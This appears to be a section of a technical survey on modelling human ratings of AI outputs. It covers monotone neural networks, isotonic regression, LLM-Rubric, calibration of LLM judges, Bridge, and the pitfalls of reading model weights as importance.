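The network is monotone if no weight is negative and ρ never decreases. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) keep each weight positive by training an unrestricted number v and using log(1 + exp(v)) as the weight.

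If the activation is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, this recipe makes the whole network convex too, as *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains. With the common ReLU function max(0, z), which is convex, the network can fit the example as 1 + c + 2 × max(0, c + s − 1), but it can't fit a criterion with diminishing returns. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2023) solved this by adding other versions of the activation, including a mirror image that bends the opposite way. Its first layer uses the absolute value of a weight where the output should rise with the feature, and the negative of that value where the output should fall. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) uses this design to model an energy that must rise with entropy and fall with volume.

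A later paper, *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025), proves that ReLU networks with at least four layers and no positive weights can approximate any monotone function. A layer with no positive weights reverses the direction of every effect, and a second such layer restores it.

Other methods leave the weights free. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* splits a trained network into two-layer blocks and verifies that each is monotone, so it can fail to certify a monotone network that contains a non-monotone block. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) searches for violations and enforces monotonicity when the network makes a prediction. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) adds a penalty for violations during training, which does not guarantee monotonicity.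 In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), a network trained with a penalty still violated its constraint. The paper's own method uses a slack variable to turn the inequality constraint into an equation. It had no violations on a dense grid in any of ten runs, though there could still be violations between grid points, and it fitted better than a constrained network.

The next table compares the families for nine features on a five-point scale. The sizes of the last two models are only examples.

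| Model | Parameters | What a reader can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative linear | 10 | Every weight |
| Additive | 37 | Nine curves |
| Lattice, two grid points per feature | 512, plus calibrators | Nine calibrators and the rating at any corner |
| Isotonic regression | One per combination in the data, up to 1,953,125 | The rating of any combination |
| 100 boosted trees with four leaves each | 400 leaf values and 300 splits | Single trees, or plots of the output |
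| Neural network, four hidden layers of 16 units | 993 | Plots of the output |

Models that give the same ratings at the corners can give different ratings between them. When correctness and clarity are both 0.5, the lattice formula gives a rating of 2, while the ReLU formula gives 1.5. Gupta and colleagues also describe a faster method, simplex interpolation, which uses only D + 1 corners for each prediction and gives 2.5 from the same table. All three models are monotone and fit the four corner ratings perfectly, so choosing between them requires data from the middle of the range.

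### How badly simple models can fit

More flexible models are worth their drawbacks only if simpler models cannot represent human judgements. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) study how evaluators combine scores on several criteria into an overall score, assuming only that the overall score is a monotone function of the criterion scores. They prove three negative results about simpler models.

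The first concerns accuracy. For any number of criteria from two up, with at least four possible scores each, some monotone function exists that no generalised additive model can fit well, even with every possible interaction between criteria. Formally, the models have the form

f(x) = F(Σ_I γ_I × Π_{i in I} hᵢ(xᵢ))

where the sum runs over all subsets I of the criteria. This form includes a calibrated lattice with two grid points per feature, so even a lattice with 512 entries can't represent every monotone function. Kitch and Shah describe the resulting error as being as bad as random guessing "up to a constant factor".

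The proof shows only that the worst-case mean squared error is at least 1/18,432 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The true worst case may be larger, but the proof doesn't show that it is large enough for a developer to notice.

The second result concerns ranking, and applies to generalised additive models without interactions. Its core is a set of nine ratings:

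| | Clarity 1 | Clarity 2 | Clarity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Correctness 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Correctness 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

At clarity 2, raising correctness from 1 to 2 moves the rating from 2 to 5. At clarity 1, raising correctness from 2 to 3 moves the rating from 3 to 4, which is within that range. In a sum, the step from 1 to 2 must therefore be larger than the step from 2 to 3. But at clarity 2, raising correctness from 2 to 3 moves the rating from 5 to 8, and at clarity 3, raising it from 1 to 2 moves the rating from 6 to 7, which is again within the range. The step from 2 to 3 must therefore be the larger one, which is a contradiction. Applying a non-decreasing F to the sum doesn't remove the contradiction, because F never reverses an order.

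Kitch and Shah extend this pattern to larger grids and prove that a constant share of all pairs can end up in the wrong order. The guaranteed share is again small, roughly 1 pair in 81 when the number of possible scores is a multiple of three. In the table above, the best-fitting additive model reverses two of the 36 pairs and has an R-squared of 0.94.

The third result is more worrying for anyone who reads weights as measures of importance. Suppose people score an answer 1 if it is both correct and clear and 0 otherwise, so the two criteria matter equally. For every two correct but unclear answers, the data contain one that is clear but wrong and one that is both correct and clear. A linear model without a constant then gives correctness a weight of 0.2 and clarity a weight of 0.4. The data have no noise, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of answers.

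The fitted weights can even reverse the true order of importance. Suppose an answer scores 0.25 if it is only correct, 0 if it is only clear and 1 if it is both. If the data contain no clear but wrong answers, the fitted weights are 0.25 for correctness and 0.75 for clarity. This is partly a missing-data problem, since no method could learn the rating of an answer type that nobody rated.

All three are existence results: they show that bad cases are possible, and say nothing about how often people's preferences resemble them.

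### Pulling isotonic regression towards a straight line

Isotonic regression can learn any monotone function but may fit noise when data are scarce, while a linear model needs little data but may have the wrong shape. Kitch and Shah's algorithm searches between the two. It chooses a monotone function f and a non-negative linear function g together, to minimise

average of (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² over the ratings + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))² over the distinct combinations

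With λ = 0 this is isotonic regression, and as λ grows the solution approaches a linear model. The algorithm fits the function on three quarters of the data for each of 20 values of λ, including zero and infinity. It keeps the value with the smallest error on the remaining quarter and refits the model on all the data. For a combination that isn't in the data, it extends the linear model if λ is infinite and otherwise takes the midpoint of the range that monotonicity allows.

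Two theorems support this design. If the true function is linear, the algorithm's worst-case error exceeds that of linear regression by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of λ values. If the function is only monotone and every combination has some chance of appearing, the error tends to zero as the sample size N grows. With D criteria, the bound on this error shrinks roughly as N^(−1/D), so halving it takes about four times as much data for two criteria, 64 times for six and 512 times for nine. The actual error may fall faster than the bound.

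### Simulations and hotel ratings

Kitch and Shah first tested the algorithm on invented preferences with two criteria, five possible scores for each, and between 50 and 1,000 noisy ratings. They used three functions from economics: linear, Cobb–Douglas and Leontief. The Cobb–Douglas function multiplies powers of the scores, x₁^a₁ × x₂^a₂. The Leontief function takes the lower of two weighted scores, min(a₁x₁, a₂x₂), so the weaker quality determines the rating.

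The algorithm and linear regression had similar errors when preferences were linear. On Leontief preferences, linear regression's error was about 1.2 times the algorithm's with 50 ratings and more than 13 times with 1,000. The algorithm also beat monotone boosted trees on linear, Cobb–Douglas and Leontief preferences. A monotone network built following Runje and Shankaranarayana matched the algorithm on the first two but did much worse on Leontief preferences.

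These simulations show the drawbacks of assuming straight lines, but not of assuming an additive form, because Kitch and Shah did not include a generalised additive model in the comparison. Such a model could represent all three functions, since logarithms turn the Cobb–Douglas product into a sum, and steep enough curves with a suitable F can reproduce the Leontief minimum exactly on a finite scale.

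The largest test on real data used Tripadvisor reviews in which people rated a hotel overall and on value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. The 2019 data contained 332,349 reviews. On reviews held back for testing, the algorithm had a mean squared error of 0.217, compared with 0.245 for linear regression, a statistically significant reduction of 11.6%. The typical error fell from 0.49 to 0.47 stars.

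Much of the remaining error comes from people who give identical scores on the six criteria but different overall ratings. To estimate this part, Kitch and Shah fitted a monotone function of the six scores directly to the test reviews, choosing the one with the lowest possible error. They call any error above this minimum the reducible error. It was 0.041 for linear regression and 0.013 for the algorithm, or 69% lower. For business, couples and family trips, the reduction was between 54% and 61%. The algorithm therefore recovered the travellers' shared preferences far better than linear regression did, but predicted individual ratings only slightly better.

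Allowing curves and interactions mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The monotone network's reducible error was 0.014 on the 2019 data and within 0.002 of the algorithm's on the other three sets, a difference smaller than the margin of error. The monotone trees did somewhat worse, with reducible errors of 0.016 to 0.023.

The fitted function also showed diminishing returns. With the other criteria at three stars, raising service from one star to two had a large effect, while raising it from four to five had almost none. A linear model can't represent this, but an additive model with monotone curves can. Kitch and Shah didn't test one on the hotel data either, so it's unclear how much of the 69% requires interactions and how much requires only curves.

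Results on smaller datasets were weaker. For peer reviews from 2023 to 2025 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, the algorithm reduced prediction error by 1.8% to 4.5%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. On 3,850 evaluations of robot designs for NASA, it made no difference. For a subgroup with 89 evaluations, the procedure selected the purely linear model. A developer with a few thousand human ratings of AI outputs has a dataset closer in size to these than to the hotel data, and should probably start with a linear or additive model.

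### Human and LLM reviewers

Researchers can also use the fitted functions to compare evaluators. Kitch and Shah took about 27,900 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and similar numbers of reviews of the same papers by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, two language models from 2024. Each review included scores from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, and an overall rating from 1 to 10. They fitted one function to each group of reviews.

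| Reviewer | Error no monotone function can remove | Mean squared distance from the human function |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.321 | 0.971 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.139 | 5.157 |
| Humans | 1.251 | – |

GPT-4o turned its criterion scores into overall ratings much more consistently than people did. This is partly expected, because one model wrote all its reviews, whereas the human reviews came from many people with different priorities. But Llama was nearly as inconsistent as the humans, so using a single model doesn't guarantee a consistent rule. Based on the square roots of the distances, GPT-4o's function typically differed from the human one by about 1 point, and Llama's by 2.3.

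These figures describe only the step from criterion scores to the overall rating. An LLM reviewer could combine its scores exactly as people do and still give unsound papers high marks for soundness. GPT-4o also used a narrower range of criterion scores than people did, so part of its function is based on few or no reviews. Kitch and Shah consider the analysis too limited for firm conclusions about the models.

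### What ICLR 2026 reviewers reward

The clearest evidence of interactions comes from the 75,859 reviews of ICLR 2026, which rated papers overall on a scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The three criteria have only 64 possible combinations of scores, so each combination has almost 1,200 reviews on average. Among the values of λ tried, cross-validation chose λ = 0, which gives plain isotonic regression, and the linear model had the largest error.

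One more point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other two criteria had scores of 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they had scores of 3 or 4. This is the same kind of interaction as in the four-answer example, where clarity counts only if the answer is correct. A weighted sum can't express it, but a small lattice could, and so could a sum passed through an F that gets steeper towards the top. The result therefore doesn't show that a model of this size needs full isotonic regression.

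Kitch and Shah used Shapley values to measure each criterion's importance without weights. A criterion's Shapley value is how much it reduces the prediction error, averaged over the orders in which the criteria could be added to the model. The contribution criterion accounted for 47% of the total reduction, followed by soundness and then presentation.

Kitch and Shah also compared each reviewer's overall rating with the fitted function's rating for the same criterion scores. The median difference was 0.8 points, and 1% of reviews differed by more than 3. They then simulated a conference that accepts the 29% of papers with the highest average rating. Replacing every reviewer's rating with the fitted one changed 16% of the decisions. However, many papers lie close to the threshold, and in the same simulation about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their rating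 by one level.

At the real conference, area chairs (senior reviewers) make the decisions without applying a fixed threshold. A large difference is also not necessarily an error, because a reviewer may have marked a paper down for a flaw that none of the three criteria covers, just as a person would mark down the file-recovery reply for a command that wipes the disk.

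## Whose judgement the model predicts, and how well

The function Kitch and Shah fitted to the ICLR reviews describes what reviewers reward on average, but individual reviewers depart from it. Anyone who trains a scoring model on ratings of AI outputs therefore has to choose whether it should predict one particular person's rating, a group's average rating, or the distribution of ratings, meaning the share of people who would give each score. Accuracy figures for different targets are not comparable.

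### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose four people rate three answers from 1 to 5:

| Answer | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| K | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| M | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

A model that returns 2, 3 and 4 predicts the averages perfectly. Compared with the twelve individual ratings, the same model is wrong by one point half the time. Its mean squared error is 0.5 and its R-squared is only 0.57, because the twelve ratings have a variance of 1.17. No model that sees only the answer can do better. It has to give one number for four different ratings, and the average is the number with the smallest squared error. In general, for models that don't know who is rating,

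highest possible R-squared = variance of the answers' average ratings / variance of all ratings

A model that is given the rater's identity can predict all twelve ratings exactly by subtracting a point for Ana and adding one for Dan. Disagreement between real raters is less regular because people value different qualities. The same person may also rate the same answer differently on another day, and no model can predict that variation.

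Averages are also noisy when only a few people rate each answer. If we average ratings from k people drawn at random from a large population that disagrees as these four do, the highest possible R-squared is 0.57 for k = 1, 0.80 for k = 3 and 0.93 for k = 10. Researchers can therefore report a higher R-squared just by averaging more ratings per answer. Accuracy in predicting preferences has a similar limit. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model with no information about the person choosing can predict at most 70% of choices correctly, even if its stated probability of 0.7 is exactly right.

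The average also hides disagreement. An answer that everyone rates 3 has the same average as one that half the audience rates 1 and the other half rates 5. A developer deciding whether to release the second answer would want to know about the split. A model of the distribution can show it because it assigns a probability to every score. Researchers can judge such a model by how much probability it gave to the ratings people chose.

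### LLM-Rubric: nine questions and 24 raters

LLM-Rubric, which Hashemi and colleagues first published in 2024, predicts a distribution of ratings for each named person. It is an early example that uses ratings from real people, whereas the ten-judge study used simulated judges. The people rated conversations in which a chatbot answered questions about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The researchers used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to write the conversations and to score them.

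The training data came from 250 conversations, in which five versions of the chatbot each talked with a simulated user once on each of 50 topics from search-engine queries. Three professional annotators from a pool of 24 rated each conversation, which gave 741 usable sets of ratings, or about 31 per annotator. For the final test, 13 of the annotators talked to three of the chatbots themselves and rated their own 223 conversations.

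People and GPT-3.5 answered the same nine questions. Four were about sources: whether the documents could answer the user's questions, how many claims had citations, whether the citations supported the claims, and whether better sources were available. The others covered naturalness, redundancy, conciseness, the number of exchanges, and the user's overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-3.5 answered each question separately, and its answer probabilities form the list of features x.

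A small neural network turns these features into probabilities for the ratings of person a:

z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1, x])

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)[1, z₁])

probabilities = softmax((V + Vᵃ)[1, z₂])

Here σ is an activation function, and softmax converts a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. All raters share W₁, W₂ and V, while each rater has their own matrices, marked a. The researchers trained the network on all nine questions, then trained it further on overall satisfaction alone. The prediction is the average of the resulting distribution. Even the smallest network they tried has more than 250 weights per rater, which is a lot for 31 conversations with up to nine answers each. They stopped training early to limit overfitting.

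This network isn't constrained to be monotone, so a better citation score can lower predicted satisfaction. A developer who wanted to guarantee monotonicity could replace the answer probabilities with the probabilities of scoring at least 2, at least 3 and at least 4. Moving probability to a higher answer never lowers any of these, so the usual constraints would apply. The question about the number of exchanges would need different treatment, because the number of exchanges, like length, has a best value in the middle. Its answers, numbered 1 to 3, are "fewer would be better", "more are needed" and "about right".

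### What the nine questions added

The table gives the error (RMSE) and correlation for predictions of overall satisfaction. The network in the fourth row has weights for each rater but uses only GPT-3.5's answer to the satisfaction question. The oracle is LLM-Rubric with an unrealistic advantage, since it also receives the rater's own answers to the other eight questions.

| Method | Error, simulated users | Correlation | Error, real users | Correlation |
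|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 0.82 | – | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5, hard score | 0.984 | 0.153 | 1.186 | 0.106 |
| GPT-3.5, soft score | 0.856 | 0.182 | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Network, one question | 0.801 | 0.198 | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| LLM-Rubric, nine questions | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| Oracle | 0.237 | 0.611 | 0.289 | 0.717 |

When asked directly to predict satisfaction, GPT-3.5 had a larger error than guessing the same score every time. FActScore, an automatic estimate of the share of factually correct sentences, had a correlation of only about 0.2 with satisfaction. Predictions based on the nine questions were much better than either.

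Part of the gain with simulated users may come from detecting whether a conversation has references. One of the five chatbots had no access to documents, so its conversations contained no references and the features for the four questions about sources were all zero. Raters gave these conversations an average of 2.3 for satisfaction, compared with about 3.0 for the rest. A model given only this information about references would therefore reach a correlation of about 0.3. With real users the difference in satisfaction was much smaller, and the same information would give a correlation of only 0.08, so it can't explain the 0.350 in that test.

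Hashemi and colleagues also removed parts of the system and tested it again on the real conversations. Without the weights for individual raters, the correlation fell from 0.350 to 0.198, the largest drop from any change to the network or its training. Dropping the redundancy question made almost no difference, but dropping the question about how many claims had citations cut the correlation to 0.075. Oddly, the network did much worse with the remaining eight questions than with only one, which gave 0.211. A network with this many weights may be unstable when trained on 741 sets of ratings, so these drops are poor evidence of how much each criterion matters to people. More of the same data would probably not help much, because accuracy had nearly stopped improving once the network had 80% of the ratings.

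The oracle's correlation of 0.717 corresponds to an R-squared of at most 0.51, so even a person's own answers to the other eight questions leave about half the variance in their satisfaction unexplained. Either the rubric misses something they care about or their ratings are noisy.

About half of the disagreement that the oracle's individual weights account for is about how people use the scale. Removing those weights lowered the correlation on real conversations from 0.717 to 0.582, and passing the shared prediction through one non-decreasing curve per person raised it to 0.650. Such a curve keeps a monotone model monotone, so a developer can allow for strict and generous raters without losing the monotonicity guarantee.

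In another version, the network received the other raters' answers about the same conversation but no information about the target rater's habits. Its correlation on the simulated conversations was 0.362, slightly below LLM-Rubric's 0.401. Knowing how a person tends to rate helped prediction at least as much as knowing what two other people thought of the conversation.

Developers often need one score for an output, but a model of 24 people gives them 24 scores. Hashemi and colleagues suggest choosing a panel of trusted raters and averaging the ratings the model predicts for them. Lawyers searching for relevant documents might instead take the highest predicted rating, so that they review anything at least one trusted colleague would have marked relevant.

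Knowing who gave each rating helps even when the developer only wants the group's average. If Dan alone had rated answer H and Ana alone had rated answer M, both answers would have a rating of 3, although the group prefers M by two points. A model that has learned from other answers how Dan and Ana rate can correct for this.

### An error too small for its correlation

The errors and correlations reported for LLM-Rubric are incompatible if they describe the same predictions. Hashemi and colleagues note that their model's error of 0.396 is about half the constant guess's error of 0.82, and conclude that the model explains about three quarters of the variance. This follows from the errors, since 1 − (0.396/0.82)² = 0.77. But with a correlation of 0.401, R-squared can be at most 0.401², or 0.16.

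To see why, let s be the standard deviation of the ratings, t that of the predictions, m the difference between their means and r the correlation. Then

mean squared error = m² + s² + t² − 2rst = m² + (t − rs)² + s²(1 − r²)

The first two terms of the last expression can't be negative, so the RMSE is at least s√(1 − r²). The documentation of climpred, a software package for assessing forecasts, gives the same decomposition in the form of a skill score, which equals r² minus two squared bias terms. With s = 0.82 and r = 0.401, the smallest possible RMSE is 0.75. An RMSE of 0.396 would require a correlation of at least 0.88.

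The single-question network doesn't have this problem, since its error with simulated users is 0.801 and the minimum is 0.80. The networks with several questions all have errors far below their minimum, including the oracle, whose error with real users should be at least 0.55. The strangest result is for the version without the question about how many claims had citations. Its predictions were almost unrelated to the ratings (a correlation of 0.075), yet its reported error is 0.573, much lower than the constant guess's.

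The minimum error falls as the spread of ratings shrinks, but the means and standard deviations the paper reports for the three chatbots imply that the real ratings have an overall standard deviation of 0.80. LLM-Rubric's error with real users should therefore still be about 0.75 or more.

The paper describes the correlation as a test of whether the model can rank pairs of text and rater, which suggests that the researchers calculated it once over all the data. If they had instead averaged a separate correlation for each rater, differences between strict and generous raters would affect the error but not the correlation. That still wouldn't explain the result for the version without individual weights, which has no information about which raters are strict. Its correlation of 0.198 implies an error of roughly 0.78 under either method, but the paper reports 0.601. Averaging over several raters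 or test sets can't be the reason either, because each real conversation had one rater and all the real conversations formed a single test set.

The three correlations in the LLM-Rubric paper are also surprisingly close, at 0.401 (Pearson), 0.398 (Spearman) and 0.393 (Kendall). Kendall's measure, which compares the order of pairs, is usually well below Spearman's when predictions take many different values. For one regression that Sahoo and colleagues fitted to ratings of summaries, Kendall's was 0.214 and Spearman's was 0.292. The LLM-Rubric correlations may therefore come from coarser scores than the averages used to calculate the error. But rounding alone is unlikely to reduce a correlation from 0.88 to 0.40.

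The paper gives no formula that resolves this, so it is unclear whether the errors, the correlations or both are wrong. Recomputing both from one set of held-out predictions would settle this. If the correlations are right, LLM-Rubric's error is only about 8% lower than that of a constant guess. The conclusion that nine questions work better than one is safer, because both measures support it.

The researchers also found that the model's probabilities were well calibrated for simulated users, with an average gap of less than 0.05 between predicted and observed frequencies for each of the four scores. This does not show that its predictions distinguish between individual conversations, because a model that always predicted the overall share of each score would also be calibrated.

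### Regression on a judge's score and explanation

Sahoo and colleagues predict one rating per output and don't model individual raters. Their simplest version is a regression that adds a constant, the LLM judge's score times a weight, and a weighted sum of the numbers that encode the judge's written explanation. If the weight on the score is 1 and the constant and other weights are 0, the regression reproduces the judge's score, so in principle it can always do at least as well as the judge. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting.

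They tested it with two small judge models: Prometheus, a model trained to evaluate text, and Llama 3.1 8B, a general model. The labels in the table below are human ratings, on a seven-point scale for summaries and a five-point scale for HelpSteer2. The training sets contained only 859 and 2,030 ratings.

| Data and judge | Mean squared error, judge alone | With regression | Correlation, judge alone | With regression |
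|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Prometheus | 6.35 | 2.63 | 0.317 | 0.323 |
| Summaries, Llama | 4.70 | 2.70 | 0.277 | 0.225 |
| HelpSteer2, Prometheus | 2.23 | 1.43 | 0.197 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 2.19 | 1.37 | 0.223 | 0.290 |

The comparison showing this fall in error doesn't include a constant guess. By the inequality from the LLM-Rubric example, the variance of the ratings is at most the mean squared error divided by 1 − r², which is 2.84 for the summaries and 1.49 for HelpSteer2. That variance is the mean squared error from always predicting the average rating, so a constant guess would achieve at least about 85% of the reduction in error in every row of the table. The regression mostly corrects the average and spread of the judges' scores, and its R-squared can't exceed about 0.10 in any row.

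Llama 3.1 70B, a larger judge, had an error of 5.14 on the summaries, nearly twice that of the regressions, but its scores had a correlation of 0.448 with the human ratings. A straight-line correction with two fitted numbers could reduce its error to about 2.3, lower than that of either regression. When a judge's scores correlate weakly with human ratings, choosing a better judge or measuring more criteria may help more than a more elaborate correction.

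The method did better on some pairwise choices, although the labels there were not human. One dataset pairs good answers with fluent answers that contain a deliberate error. Sahoo and colleagues had the judge assess the two answers separately and applied a Bradley–Terry model to the differences. This raised accuracy from 65% to 78% with Prometheus and from 62% to 80% with Llama. On the second dataset, where GPT-4 had ranked the answers, the same correction raised accuracy from 62.5% to 71.1% with Prometheus but barely changed it with Llama (64.2% to 63.5%). Both judges reached about 71% without correction when they compared the two answers directly. These results show that the method can identify answers with a deliberate error or imitate GPT-4, but they don't show how well it predicts human judgements. The work has since appeared in a journal as *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score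 Calibration* (2026).

### Bridge: naming the differences between people and the judge

A correction based on an encoded explanation doesn't tell the developer what the judge gets wrong. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use named properties of the output instead, such as its length, formatting or sentiment. Their model, Bridge, assumes that every output has a hidden score z for people, and that cutoffs on this score determine the ratings:

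P(rating is at most k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(cutoff k − z)))

The LLM judge has cutoffs of its own and a different hidden score,

z(judge) = β × z(people) + γ₁x₁ + … + γ_d x_d

where x₁ to x_d are the named properties. Each γ measures how much more the judge rewards a property than people do. If both like long answers equally, the γ for length is zero and the correction leaves length alone.

To fit the model, the researchers first find the hidden scores and cutoffs that best reproduce the judge's answer probabilities. They then fit the human ratings to the judge's hidden scores and the named properties. With a five-point scale and three properties, the second step estimates only eight numbers: four cutoffs, β and three γs. Fitting doesn't require access to the judge's internal weights.

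Suppose β is 1, the γ for length is 0.3 per hundred words, and the judge gives a score of 2.0 to both a 200-word answer and a 500-word answer. Subtracting the excess credit for length gives hidden human scores of 1.4 for the shorter answer and 0.5 for the longer one. If people can only approve or disapprove, and the cutoff is zero for both the judge and people, the judge's probability of approval is 0.88 for both answers, and the corrected probabilities are 0.80 and 0.62.

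Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six LLM judges on human ratings from BigGen Bench, a collection of varied tasks, and on human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. They report that Bridge's predictions were more accurate, better calibrated and closer to the human distributions than the judges' uncorrected probabilities. Predictions improved even when the model used no named properties and only rescaled the judge's score and fitted new cutoffs. The method also gives a confidence interval for each γ and a test of whether it differs from zero.

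That test makes the strong assumption that the judge's hidden score has no random error. Suppose the judge sometimes misreads an answer, and longer answers really are better on average. Length then helps to predict the quality that the judge missed, so the fitted γ understates how much the judge overrates long answers, and could even be negative. Bridge also corrects one judge at a time, so it does not address the influences shared by several judges that Zhao and colleagues studied in *CARE*.

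Bridge predicts a distribution, but a single hidden score, z, determines its shape. Two answers with the same z receive the same probabilities for every rating, so the model can't distinguish an answer that everyone rates 3 from one that divides people between 1 and 5. LLM-Rubric can in principle distinguish them because it predicts different ratings for different people, but it needs ratings from each of those people.

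## What can be learned from reading the model

Developers often call a scoring model interpretable when its weights or curves fit on one page, but the word can mean three different things. A model is transparent if a person can see the whole function, predictable if a person can tell how editing an output will change its score, and explanatory if the function shows why people judge outputs as they do.

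The file-recovery formula is transparent because it consists of four numbers. A developer can check this using only the model, by giving readers some feature values and seeing whether they can work out the score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, points out that additive models meet this standard only to a degree, depending on whether they include interactions or apply a further function to the sum.

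Predictability also depends on how the features change when the text is edited. If someone adds a 20-word warning to the file-recovery reply, the formula subtracts 0.05 points for length. But it doesn't show whether the LLM judge will change its clarity score, and each point of clarity is worth 0.25. To test predictability, the developer has to edit real outputs, ask readers to predict the new scores, and compare their predictions with the actual scores.

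To claim that the function explains people's ratings, researchers would have to show raters versions of an output that differ in one property and check whether the ratings change as the function predicts. Accuracy on ordinary outputs is not enough, because a feature can predict ratings without influencing them. For instance, the formula's weight on length may only correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

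### Ten judges and 14 simulated raters

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues tested a transparent model in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. They took 2,000 prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and had ten LLM judges score each answer from 0 to 4. Each judge scored one criterion: truthfulness, harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty, explanatory depth, instruction following, clarity, conciseness, logical consistency or creativity. A language model, rather than people, then rated the answers while playing 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a CEO. The label for each answer was the score from one persona picked at random.

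| Method | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain mean of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 0.578 |

The test set had only about 400 answers, so the neural network's lead of 0.003 over the additive model is negligible, and transparency did not measurably reduce performance. The additive model's curves improved on the linear model's result by only 0.03. The paper's description of the linear model could mean a rescaled version of the plain mean instead of a model with ten separate weights.

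The additive model's R-squared rose from 0.575 on individual ratings to 0.695 when the label was the average of all 14 personas. For single personas it ranged from 0.442 (the child) to 0.693 (a student). A model's R-squared on individual ratings is its R-squared on the averages multiplied by the highest R-squared that disagreement between personas allows. That maximum is therefore at least 0.575/0.695, or 0.83, so disagreement accounts for at most 17% of the variance in the labels. The model leaves 42.5% unexplained, which suggests that most of the shortfall has another cause, such as properties that none of the ten judges measured. Sprejer and colleagues conclude instead from these results that the diversity of preferences limits performance more than the method does.

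The researchers also corrupted the data by replacing some personas with versions that rated up to 2 points too high or too low, added random noise of about 3 points, or squeezed their ratings into the range from 2 to 8. R-squared stayed above 0.50 with noise in 30% of the training data. Systematic shifts and squeezed ratings did more damage, and R-squared fell below 0.40 when they affected half of the data.

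Another test distorted the judges' scores without changing their order, for example by making the judges too strict. The plain mean lost up to 40% of its R-squared, while the R-squared of the learned models changed little. The paper attributes this to the models learning a correction for each judge during training, which implies that they were trained on the distorted scores. A flexible curve can undo such a distortion almost by construction, so a judge that changes after training would be a harder test.

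This study didn't constrain the curves to be monotone, so a higher truthfulness score could lower the prediction in places. Sprejer and colleagues also didn't model uncertainty or report any measure of calibration. Because language models supplied both the features and the labels, the curves at best describe how one language model imitates 14 kinds of people, and they can't explain human judgement.

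### Why one minus the p-value is a poor measure of importance

Sprejer and colleagues ranked the judges by importance, which they defined as one minus the p-value of a judge's curve. Truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency ranked highest, while honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth ranked lowest, a result they call concerning for safety-critical applications.

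A p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least as strong as the one in the data if the true effect were zero. It helps to show whether an effect exists, but not how large it is. Suppose that in a model about as accurate as this one, with uncorrelated judge scores, a rise of one standard deviation in judge A's score raises the label by 0.5 standard deviations, and the same rise for judge B raises it by 0.1. With 1,600 training answers, the standard error of each effect is about 0.016. Both p-values are practically zero, and both judges get an importance of 1.00, although judge A's effect is five times as large as judge B's.

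With 100 answers, the standard error is 0.065, and an estimate of 0.1 for judge B gives an importance of 0.88. The raters' tastes are the same in both cases, and only the amount of data differs. A judge with no effect has an average importance of 0.5, because its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The ranking was stable over 20 training runs that differed in smoothing strength and curve flexibility, but this doesn't show that it would hold for a new sample of answers. A more useful measure is how much accuracy on unseen answers falls when the developer removes a judge and refits the model. The height of the judge's curve, in rating points, is also easy to understand.

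Even a good measure would leave the result for harmlessness ambiguous. The personas may not have cared about harm. Nearly every answer in the sample may have been harmless, so that the judge's score hardly varied. Or other judges may already have marked the harmful answers down. A developer could safely drop the harmlessness judge only in the third case, and only while the other judges kept marking those answers down. Importance depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the raters, as Kitch and Shah's theorem on misread weights also shows.

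### When features overlap

Two judges that measure similar things produce correlated scores, and this makes their individual weights unreliable. If two features with equal spread have a correlation of r, the standard error of each weight is larger than it would be without the correlation by a factor of

1 / √(1 − r²)

At r = 0.9 the factor is 2.3. The errors in the two weights are also correlated at −r, so when one weight is too high, the other is usually too low. Suppose both true weights are 0.20 and each has a standard error of 0.115. One sample of ratings might give weights of 0.31 and 0.09, and another might give the reverse. The sum of the two weights has a standard error of only 0.05, so predictions hardly change when both judges agree about an answer. Test accuracy therefore doesn't reveal the problem, and a monotone constraint doesn't prevent it, because all these weights are positive.

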